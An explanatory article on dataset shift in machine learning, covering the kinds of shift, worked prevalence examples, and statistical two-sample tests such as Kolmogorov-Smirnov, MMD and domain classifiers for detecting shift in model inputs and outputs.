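# Detecting, characterizing and decomposing dataset shift in real data

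## What does it mean for a whole dataset to shift, and what kinds of shift are there?

A predictive machine-learning model learns from past examples how a set of inputs relates to an outcome. A hospital might train one on the records of earlier patients, then use it to estimate the probability of a disease from a new patient's symptoms. Standard methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, so that each combination of symptoms and disease is as common as before. An epidemic can break that assumption, as can using the model at another hospital with different patients. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues grouped such situations under the name *dataset shift* in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009).

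X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, also called the label. The data for training and validating the model come from the *source* distribution, P, and the cases on which people use the model come from the *target* distribution, Q. Each is a *joint distribution*, meaning that it assigns a probability to every combination of a value of X and a value of Y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines dataset shift as any difference between these two distributions, P(X,Y) ≠ Q(X,Y).

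An analyst can't observe P or Q directly, only a *batch*, which is a finite set of cases from one of them, such as one month's admissions. Shift is a property of the population the batch came from, so one unusual patient record is poor evidence of it, and a population can shift a lot even when every record in it looks ordinary.

### Two factorizations and six kinds of shift

Any joint distribution splits into factors in two equally valid ways:

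P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The split into P(X) and P(Y|X) separates how common each set of symptoms is from how probable the disease is among patients who have them. The split into P(Y) and P(X|Y) separates how common the disease is from the symptoms that sick and healthy people show. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the kinds of shift by which of these four components change and which stay fixed.

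An *input shift* is any change in P(X), whether or not the other components change. A *covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from present smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit. An analyst can observe an input shift in records without outcomes, but needs outcomes to check that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found several that hold P(Y|X) fixed and one that requires it to change.

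Even when covariate shift holds, the model's predictions may get worse. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship may be adequate where the training cases lie but badly off where the new ones do, even though the curve hasn't changed. Storkey attributes this to choosing too simple a model, since a correct model of P(Y|X) gives the right prediction for any X, however common that X has become.

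In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change, among other names. González and colleagues stress that showing P(Y) has changed is not enough to establish label shift, because P(X|Y) may have changed too.

A *conditional shift*, which many authors call concept shift, is any change in P(Y|X). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy opacities on chest X-rays, which doctors might label as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020 but would earlier have labelled as bacterial pneumonia. Some papers define these terms differently. For problems where the inputs cause the outcome, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for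 a change in P(X|Y).

*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the make-up of a population that consists of groups. The distribution within each group stays the same, and only the groups' shares change. Storkey, under the name "source component shift", thinks it may be the most common form of all; one of his examples is a product that comes from several factories in proportions that depend on the retailer's supply chain. What it does to the other components depends on how the groups differ:

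- If sick people show the same symptoms in every group, and healthy people do too, then new shares can only alter P(Y), and the result is a label shift.
- If patients with the same symptoms run the same risk in every group, new shares can only alter P(X), and the result is a covariate shift.
- If the groups differ in both respects, neither assumption survives in general.

Age is a typical example of the last kind. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) analyses a variable that influences both the disease and the inputs. When the distribution of that variable changes, the probability of disease given the inputs, P(Y|X), generally changes too, but the probability given both the inputs and the variable stays the same. Adding age as an input can therefore let a model rely on a stable relationship.

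The remaining term, *mixed shift*, covers cases in which several components change at once and neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such shifts were rarer than the others and "impossible to solve", but Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, consider them the majority in real settings. Labels such as "temporal shift" or "group shift" describe where a difference came from. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, *distribution shift*, treat these labels as largely orthogonal to the division by components.

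### A symptom and a disease

A small example shows how the kinds of shift overlap. Let X be a symptom and Y a disease, each either present (1) or absent (0). In the source population, 20% of patients have the disease, and the symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Then an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50%, while the disease still produces the symptom exactly as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses an outbreak of this kind to motivate label shift. The example here is pure label shift by construction, because P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same.

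The other components follow by arithmetic. In the source, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of all patients have the symptom. Patients who are also sick make up 0.16 of that 0.32, so the probability of disease given the symptom is 0.50. In the target, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 of all patients have the symptom, and those who are also sick make up 0.40 of that 0.50, so the probability is 0.80.

| Component | Source | Target |
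|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1), patients with the disease | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P(X=1∣Y=1), symptom among the sick | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(X=1∣Y=0), symptom among the healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(X=1), patients with the symptom | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| P(Y=1∣X=1), disease among those with the symptom | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1∣X=0), disease among those without it | 0.059 | 0.20 |

A rise in prevalence alone has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X). The pure label shift is therefore also an input shift and a conditional shift when we factorize the joint distribution as P(X)P(Y|X). It is not a covariate shift, which would leave P(Y|X) unchanged.

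The outbreak changes P(Y|X) even though the disease and its symptom are the same as before. González and colleagues note that it seems sensible at first to suppose that P(Y|X) stays constant when what it means to belong to a class has not changed. Bayes' rule explains the change. The odds of disease in the population rose from 1:4 before the outbreak to 1:1 after it, and this fourfold increase multiplies every patient's odds by four. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 for patients with the symptom, and from 1:16 to 1:4 for patients without it. A model that learned the source probabilities would still give a patient with the symptom a 50% chance of being ill, when the right figure is 80%.

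The covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can both hold when X determines Y. If every sick patient had the symptom and no healthy patient did, P(Y|X) would be 0 or 1 at any prevalence, so an outbreak would satisfy both definitions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls such cases degenerate.

### Why the direction of cause guides the choice of assumption

Researchers usually assume covariate shift when X causes Y and label shift when Y causes X. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain why in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. The distribution of an effect given its cause describes a mechanism, and they assume that this mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause. A change in how common the causes are therefore gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change too. They find this assumption plausible for a natural mechanism that does not adjust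 to the inputs we give it.

When X causes Y, as smoking causes lung cancer, the mechanism is P(Y|X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X), which should leave that mechanism unchanged. When Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and it should stay the same under label shift, which is a change in P(Y). Handwriting recognition is another example of Y causing X, since a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image that the model must classify. In such problems, P(Y|X) follows from P(X|Y) and P(Y) by Bayes' rule and is not itself a mechanism, so it changes whenever P(Y) changes, as it did in the outbreak. Storkey points out that a model of P(Y|X) can perform well in either causal direction as long as nothing shifts, so its good performance is not evidence that it will still work after a shift.

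Moreno-Torres and colleagues go further and build the causal direction into their definitions, so that covariate shift can occur only in problems where X causes Y. The definitions in this section are purely statistical, so the causal direction is only a reason to expect one kind of shift over another, and it supports no more than a first guess. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no unobserved factor influences both X and Y, but age often does. The mechanism linking cause to effect can also change independently. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there produces different readings for the same patient. Sepsis still causes the abnormal vital signs, but P(X|Y) has changed, so anyone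 who inferred label shift from the causal direction would be wrong.

### Detecting a shift, characterizing it, and dividing up its cost

An analyst who suspects a shift may want to know whether one has occurred, which components changed, or how much each change contributed to a loss of performance. These questions call for different data. The source data normally include both inputs X and outcomes Y. The target data may include only inputs, because outcomes are expensive to collect or slow to arrive. In Storkey's lung-cancer example, they take five years.

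Unlabelled target data is enough to detect an input shift. With enough patients, a rise in the symptom from 32% to 50% shows up without any diagnoses. Detecting a conditional shift that leaves P(X) unchanged requires target labels. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) mentions the extreme case of a two-class task in which each label's probability given the input changes from p to 1 − p. The old model is now wrong wherever it used to be right, but no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the shift, because every input is as common as before.

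*Characterizing* a shift, that is, establishing which components changed, takes either some target labels or an assumption in their place. Tasche (2023) states the obstacle: joint distributions that agree on P(X) are indistinguishable from inputs alone. Suppose the hospital knows the source figures and sees that the symptom has risen to 50%, but has no new diagnoses. At least three accounts fit the observation perfectly:

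- Under label shift, the prevalence q must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5, so half the patients are sick, and a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of being ill.
- Under covariate shift, that chance is still 50%, and overall prevalence has risen only to about 28%.
- If prevalence is still 20% and something else, an allergy season perhaps, now gives the symptom to 42.5% of healthy patients, the chance falls to 32%.

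The three accounts imply quite different treatment for the same patient. Diagnosing a modest number of patients with the symptom would help considerably in telling the accounts apart, because the expected share of sick patients differs so much between them. Collecting more unlabelled data would not help, however large the batch became.

*Dividing a performance change* among the components usually also requires some target labels, because without outcomes nobody can measure how well the model now performs. An assumption such as covariate shift can replace the labels, but then the result is only as sound as the assumption. The division also depends on the performance measure. In the outbreak, the rule "diagnose the disease when the symptom is present" is right for 80% of patients before and after, so there is no loss of accuracy to divide, but the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities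 rises from 0.118 to 0.215. In the factorization P(Y)P(X|Y), the whole increase comes from the change in P(Y), because P(X|Y) stayed the same. In the factorization P(X)P(Y|X), both components changed and each accounts for part of the increase, so the division depends on the factorization as well as the data.

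## How does a statistical test tell whether two batches of data differ?

Suppose the hospital finds the symptom in 32 of 100 records from last year and 50 of 100 from this month. The patient population may have changed, or the two batches may differ by chance because they contain different patients. A two-sample test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

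The *null hypothesis* is that both batches come from the same distribution, P = Q. The analyst summarizes the difference between the batches in one number, the *test statistic*, which tends to be larger the more the distributions differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed when the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a *significance level*, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. At a 5% level, this rule produces a false alarm in at most 5% of tests when nothing has shifted. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions do differ. It depends on how they differ and on the number of examples, so a p-value above 5% may only mean that the test had little power.

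No test has high power against every possible difference at a fixed batch size, so choosing a test means choosing which differences it should detect well. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton et al., 2012) shows this limit with an example in which a distribution Q picks at random from a fixed list of m² examples drawn from a continuous distribution P. Q is very different from P because it can produce only the values on that list. Yet more than half the time, a batch of m examples from Q contains no repeats, and such a batch is indistinguishable from m fresh examples from P.

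### One variable at a time

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* suits a single continuous variable such as age. For every age, the analyst computes the share of each batch at or below it. Plotted against age, the shares form two rising curves, and the test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between them. With n and m examples in the two batches, the p-value is approximately 2 exp(−2D²nm/(n+m)) when the batches are large. Setting this equal to the significance level α and solving for D gives the threshold:

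D = √(ln(2/α)/2) × √((n+m)/(nm))

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.358. With 1,000 examples in each batch, the second is 0.0447, so the test rejects the null hypothesis if the gap exceeds about 0.061. If 40% of source patients and 47% of target patients are under 50, and the gap is no wider at any other age, then D is 0.07, which is above that threshold, and the p-value is about 0.015.

Patient records contain many variables, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent variables, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or below however the variables depend on one another, but it reduces the power to detect real differences. The gap needed for significance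 rises to about 0.085, so the age gap of 0.07 is no longer significant.

| Examples in each batch | Smallest significant gap, 1 variable | Smallest significant gap, 32 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.085 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0085 |

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the variables are strongly correlated, but the resulting loss of sensitivity may be tolerable. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated shifts in two collections of small images and tested for them, mostly after reducing each image to a few dozen numbers or fewer. To their surprise, separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with this correction detected the shifts about as well as a test that examined all the numbers jointly.

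The usual test for categorical data is the *chi-squared test*. The analyst makes a table with one row for each batch and one column for each class, then calculates the expected count in each cell if both batches had the same class proportions. The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all cells. For C classes, the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

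In the hospital's two batches, 82 of the 200 patients have the symptom, so if the batches didn't differ, we would expect each to contain 41 patients with it and 59 without. The observed counts each differ from these by 9, so the statistic is 81/41 + 81/41 + 81/59 + 81/59 = 6.7, with a p-value of about 0.01. The same percentages in batches of 50 would give a p-value of about 0.07. The test works equally well on diagnoses, but a new batch often has none yet. Rabanser and colleagues instead applied it to the classes a model predicted.

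### Changes that no single variable shows

Suppose that half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough. In the source population the two symptoms are independent, so a quarter of patients have both. In the target population they always occur together, so half the patients have both and half have neither. Each symptom is as common as before, so a test on either one alone cannot detect the change, however large the batch. The same problem arises when the correlation between pulse and blood pressure changes but the distribution of each stays the same. A chi-squared test on the four combinations of fever and cough would find the change. But the number of combinations doubles with every added symptom, and 30 symptoms have more than a billion.

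*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all variables jointly. Gretton and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the average values of a function under P and under Q, over a chosen set of smooth functions. For a suitable set, it's enough to compare pairs of examples with a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two examples are:

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

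Here x and x′ are independent examples from P, and y and y′ are independent examples from Q. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. For fever and cough, let the similarity be 1 for two patients with the same symptoms, 0.5 if they differ in one symptom, and 0.25 if they differ in both. The average similarity is then 0.5625 between two source patients, 0.625 between two target patients, and 0.5625 between a source patient and a target patient. MMD² is 0.5625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5625 = 0.0625, so MMD detects a change that can't be seen in either symptom alone.

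The analyst estimates each average from the examples in the batches. The *unbiased estimate* leaves out each example's similarity to itself, which would inflate the within-batch averages. This estimate can be slightly negative when P and Q are equal or nearly equal.

A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the examples and γ is the *bandwidth*. The similarities in the fever example correspond to γ of about 1.2. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if P = Q, which isn't true of every kernel. With a quadratic polynomial kernel, for example, MMD is also zero when two distributions share a mean and variance but have differently shaped tails. If the bandwidth is tiny, every example resembles only itself, and if it is huge, all examples look alike. In both cases the estimate goes to zero. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth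 to the median distance between examples in the pooled batches, which they call a heuristic.

The analyst still needs to know how large an MMD chance would produce, and a *permutation test* finds out by simulation:

1. Compute MMD² for the two real batches.
2. Pool all the examples, shuffle them, and deal them into two new batches of the original sizes. Any difference between these is due to chance.
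3. Recompute MMD² for the new batches, and repeat the shuffling B times.
4. Count the shuffles whose MMD² is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.001, however different the batches are. The procedure works for any test statistic as long as the examples are independent, so ten records from one patient can't be treated as ten examples.

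A test is much more sensitive when its threshold comes from simulating the chance distribution than when it comes from a general guarantee. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-activity measurements from normal and tumour tissue, using samples of 25 with 12,600 measurements each. MMD never detected the difference in 1,000 repetitions with thresholds guaranteed to hold for any distribution, but missed it only 1% of the time with a threshold obtained by resampling the pooled data.

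### Why MMD loses power in high dimension

Differences can be harder to detect when there are more variables, although the tumour result might suggest that the number hardly matters. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that this belief comes partly from confusing estimation with testing. The error in an estimate of MMD² has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, but the true MMD² may shrink as d grows, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero.

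They also criticize the simulations behind the belief. Suppose P and Q are Gaussian distributions with unit variance and different means. If every added coordinate also shifts by 1, the total difference grows with the dimension d, so it's no surprise that power holds up. For a fair comparison, they propose keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant, which measures how much evidence an average example provides for telling two distributions apart. For these Gaussians, that means shifting one coordinate by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged. Power then fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

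The distance between two examples combines all the coordinates, so as dimensions are added, the unchanged coordinates increasingly mask the one that shifted. With the median bandwidth, Reddi and colleagues calculate that MMD² is approximately 1/((d + 2)e), where e ≈ 2.718. It drops from about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions to 0.00037 in 1,000. For Gaussians, no bandwidth makes MMD² decline more slowly than 1/d, and a much smaller bandwidth makes it decline exponentially. For Laplace distributions, even the median bandwidth gives an exponential decline. Reddi and colleagues present these calculations as a partial explanation, and *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of such tests in high dimension as largely unexplored.

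The tumour experiment is compatible with all this, because tumours presumably alter the activity of many genes, so extra measurements add evidence. An analyst should worry more when a shift affects only a few variables among thousands.

One remedy is to learn the kernel from the data. The analyst splits both batches and uses one part to train a neural network that turns each input into a short list of features. Training adjusts the network and the kernel's bandwidth to make MMD between source and target as large as possible relative to the noise in its estimate. The analyst then fixes the kernel and runs the permutation test on the other part. A kernel trained this way can ignore coordinates that haven't changed. The split is necessary because a kernel tuned to separate two particular batches will show some difference between them even if P = Q. However, splitting leaves fewer examples for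 the test.

MMD also requires a lot of computation, since it compares every pair of examples. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a statistic based on nearest neighbours that requires less. It pools a reference batch with a new one and counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference example are also reference examples. If P = Q and the batches are equally large, this should happen about half the time, and a higher count suggests a shift. In their timings on up to 32,768 examples, running time grew much more slowly than for MMD, which ran out of memory earlier. They report power competitive with kernel tests on simulated data and on detecting machine-written text. According to their formula for the amount of computation, the savings are largest when the reference batch is much smaller than the new one. Monitoring a deployed model usually involves a large source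 sample and a small new batch, so an analyst would need to swap the two roles to benefit.

### Training a classifier to tell the batches apart

If two batches come from the same distribution, nobody can do better than guessing which batch an unseen example belongs to. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test with a *domain classifier*:

1. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, using equal numbers of each.
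2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compute the probability of an accuracy at least that high from pure guessing.

The last step is a *binomial test*, because under the null hypothesis the number of correct answers has the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 1,000 held-out examples, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power for a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε, with n held-out examples:

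power ≈ Φ((ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier that is right 55% of the time gives the test a power of about 94% with 1,000 held-out examples but only 26% with 100. Holding out more examples increases n but leaves fewer for training, which tends to reduce ε. A more flexible classifier can pick up subtler differences but needs more training data.

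Published comparisons show this trade-off. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a neural-network classifier could distinguish papers from different areas of machine learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference in every trial, while MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials. Rabanser and colleagues got much worse results from a domain classifier on images. With 100 target examples, it detected 21% of their simulated shifts, while the best set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected 47%. With 10,000 examples, the classifier detected 67% and the tests 79%. They trained an 18-layer network on half of the examples, so in the smaller case it had only 50 target images, which is very few for a network of that size.

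*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two disadvantages of using accuracy as the test statistic: the examples used for training can't contribute to it, and it changes in discrete steps, which reduces the test's power. Accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier is, so a 99% probability that an example comes from the target counts the same as a 51% probability. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) therefore builds the statistic from the probabilities. When the batches are the same size, the odds that an example x comes from the target rather than the source are Q(x)/P(x). This is the likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test when both distributions are known. In practice, the advantage depends on how well the classifier estimates those odds.

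A domain classifier can also help explain a shift, since the analyst can look at the examples it most confidently assigns to the target. Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after their tests found a difference between its training and test sets. Many of the examples most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred.

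### A small p-value does not mean a large shift

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's threshold for significance is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Suppose 40% of source patients and 41% of target patients are under 50, and this is the widest gap between the two cumulative age distributions. With 1,000 patients in each batch, chance could easily produce a gap this size. With 100,000 in each, the p-value is about 0.0001, though the populations differ by the same amount. Real populations are almost never identical, so a large enough batch makes nearly any comparison significant.

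A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the pixels of the sixes in MNIST gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the test detected a shift. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless judged the shift harmless to a digit classifier, and it is barely visible to the eye.

An analyst can report the test statistic along with the p-value to show how much the batches differ. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is a gap in percentage points, and a domain classifier's accuracy is the share of examples it assigns to the right batch. MMD is harder to interpret because its scale depends on the kernel.

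*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests on simulated data with no shift, a localized shift and a large shift. None of the tests rejected the null hypothesis when there was no shift. MMD gave a p-value of 0.016 for both the localized and the large shift, and the domain-classifier test gave 0.012 for both. The p-values may match because permutation tests have a lowest possible p-value, which is about 0.016 with 60 shuffles. The classifier's accuracy did differ, at 53.1% for the localized shift and 64.9% for the large one.

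Classifier accuracy is also related to the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event and ranges from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues state that this distance equals twice the margin by which the best possible classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. In the fever and cough example, the best rule is to guess "target" whenever a patient has both symptoms or neither. This rule is right 75% of the time, so the distance is 0.5. A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best one, so its accuracy indicates only a minimum distance, which is about 0.06 for the localized shift and 0.30 for the large one.

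## What should the test look at, and how many examples does it need?

A chest X-ray may contain a million pixels. If the analyst tests each one separately, the Bonferroni correction more than doubles the gap needed for significance. If MMD compares all the pixels jointly, those that haven't changed can mask the few that have, as Reddi and colleagues found when they added coordinates. Most detectors for such data therefore reduce each input to a short list of numbers, then run a two-sample test on those numbers.

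The analyst fits the reduction on the training data but runs the test on held-out source examples and the new batch. A model often treats the examples it learned from differently from fresh ones, and that difference could look like a shift. Rabanser and colleagues compared the main options on two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, each with ten classes:

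- With *no reduction*, the test examines every feature, which means 784 pixels for a digit and 3,072 values for a photograph.
- *Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which the source data vary most and records each image's position along the first few. For CIFAR-10, 32 directions capture about 80% of the variance.
- *Sparse random projection* adds up randomly chosen features with random signs. It is quick because it doesn't need to learn anything from the data.
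- An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. An untrained autoencoder, whose weights are still random, also compresses the input, though not in a way designed to preserve anything.
- A *domain classifier* reduces each example to a guess about which batch it came from.
- The *deployed classifier* already reduces each input to a list of class probabilities, called its *softmax outputs*. The analyst can test all of these or only the class with the highest probability.

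### Testing the deployed classifier's outputs

The last option takes little extra computation, because the model computes its outputs anyway. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call it *black-box shift detection*, since it needs no access to the model's inner workings. They prove that under label shift, provided the model's errors meet a certain condition, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if P(Y) does.

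The proof is short. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts. The model is fixed, so ŷ depends only on X, and under label shift P(X|Y) stays the same. Each true class therefore receives each prediction as often as before. The share of target cases that the model puts in class i is then:

Q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(ŷ = i | Y = j) × Q(Y = j)

In the outbreak example, suppose the model diagnoses the disease whenever the symptom is present. It flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, so at prevalence q it flags a share of 0.2 + 0.6q, which is 32% before the outbreak and 50% during it. This share changes if and only if the prevalence changes. If the model instead flagged 30% of both sick and healthy patients, it would flag 30% of patients at any prevalence.

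With more classes, the model's *confusion matrix*, which contains the probability of each combination of predicted and true class, must be invertible. If it is, two different sets of class frequencies can't produce the same frequencies of predictions. Suppose a model can't distinguish viral from bacterial pneumonia and calls 60% of patients with either one "viral". Bacterial cases could then replace viral ones without changing how often it predicts each class. The analyst can check for this problem on labelled source data before deployment. It also arises when a class is so rare that the model never predicts it, in which case Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's class probabilities instead of its predicted classes, or merging classes. They also assume that every class in the target occurs in the source.

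In a trial of the method on MNIST, some of the fives were removed from the source data and a small network was trained on the rest. When half the fives were missing, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the network's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the raw images. Its power was close to that of a test that used the true labels, which would be unavailable in practice. Training the network for longer also increased power.

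A change in the outputs shows that P(X) has changed even if the label-shift assumption is false, because a fixed model can't produce a different distribution of outputs from the same distribution of inputs. But without that assumption, it doesn't show that P(Y) has changed, since the allergy season described earlier would also raise the share of positive predictions.

### Which detectors found the simulated shifts

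Rabanser and colleagues tested whether the method also works for shifts that break the label-shift assumption. They altered test images in ten ways and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 of them, except for the kernel tests, which they limited to 1,000 because of the computation involved. They ran every comparison at the 5% significance level on five random splits of the held-out data.

Three of the ten shifts added Gaussian noise of increasing strength, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by increasing amounts. Another made *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier err. The rest removed images of one class, combined that removal with a medium image change, or kept only one class and changed some of its images. For most shifts, the researchers tested affected shares of 10%, 50% and 100%.

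The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each detector found. The one-variable tests are Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction, except for a chi-squared test on the predicted class and a binomial test on the domain classifier.

| What the test examines | Numbers per image | One-variable tests, 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
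|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| Principal components | 32 | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random projection | 32 | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 22 | 46 | 57 | – | – |
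| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 | – | – |

Testing fewer numbers made little difference in itself. With 1,000 images, one-variable tests found 54% to 56% of the shifts whether they examined raw pixels or any of the four 32-number summaries. Tests on class probabilities found 70%, perhaps because a trained classifier responds to the shapes that most of these shifts distort. Keeping only the predicted class reduced detection to 46%. If a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows a cat falls from 99% to 70%, it still predicts a cat, so the test misses the change.

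The best reduction also depended on the test. With 1,000 images, MMD did worst on the class probabilities and best on the untrained autoencoder. The untrained autoencoder did slightly better than the trained one in every comparison with 1,000 images or more, so training it to rebuild images doesn't seem to have helped much with detecting shifts.

The 70% figure is an average over very different results. For one-variable tests on class probabilities, the detection rates in percent were:

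| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Strong noise | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Small image change | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Medium image change | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Large image change | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Adversarial change | 43 | 83 | 90 |
| Images of one class removed | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| One class removed, medium image change | 93 | 100 | 100 |
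| Only one class kept, medium image change | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A detector's average score therefore depends heavily on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate. Reviewers of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues also questioned averaging results over MNIST and CIFAR-10, and noted that the experiments covered only images, with no time order. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first objection some support. It reran some of the detectors on 1,000 images, and they detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10.

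The difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, described earlier, was surprising because the split was supposed to be random. Researchers now use a similar pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, as a test case. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set built to resemble a fresh sample of CIFAR-10, and *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) uses the pair to try out a new kernel test.

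### How many examples are enough

Removing images of one class was hard to detect, even though this is a label shift, for which black-box detection has a guarantee. The guarantee is only that the distribution of outputs will change, however slightly, and a rough calculation shows that the change was often small.

Each class makes up about a tenth of the images. If the classifier is accurate, removing a whole class creates a gap of about 0.10 between the original and shifted distributions of one output. Removing half the class creates a gap of about 0.047, and removing a tenth creates one of only 0.009. With ten outputs and 1,000 images in each batch, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold after the Bonferroni correction is 0.077, so only complete removal should be easy to detect. With 10,000 images in each batch, the threshold is 0.024, and removing half the class becomes detectable too. This predicts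 detection rates of one third with 1,000 images and two thirds with 10,000, close to the observed 40% and 70%.

The same formula gives a rule for batch size. When the analyst tests k numbers at significance level α, a gap of D just reaches significance if each batch contains about this many examples:

m ≈ ln(2k/α) / D²

For ten outputs at the 5% level, the test needs about 600 examples to detect a gap of 0.10, 2,400 for 0.05 and 60,000 for 0.01. These are minimum sizes, because a gap right at the threshold is significant only about half the time. Detecting the removal of a tenth of one class would take more than 70,000 images in each batch, and MNIST has only 70,000 in total.

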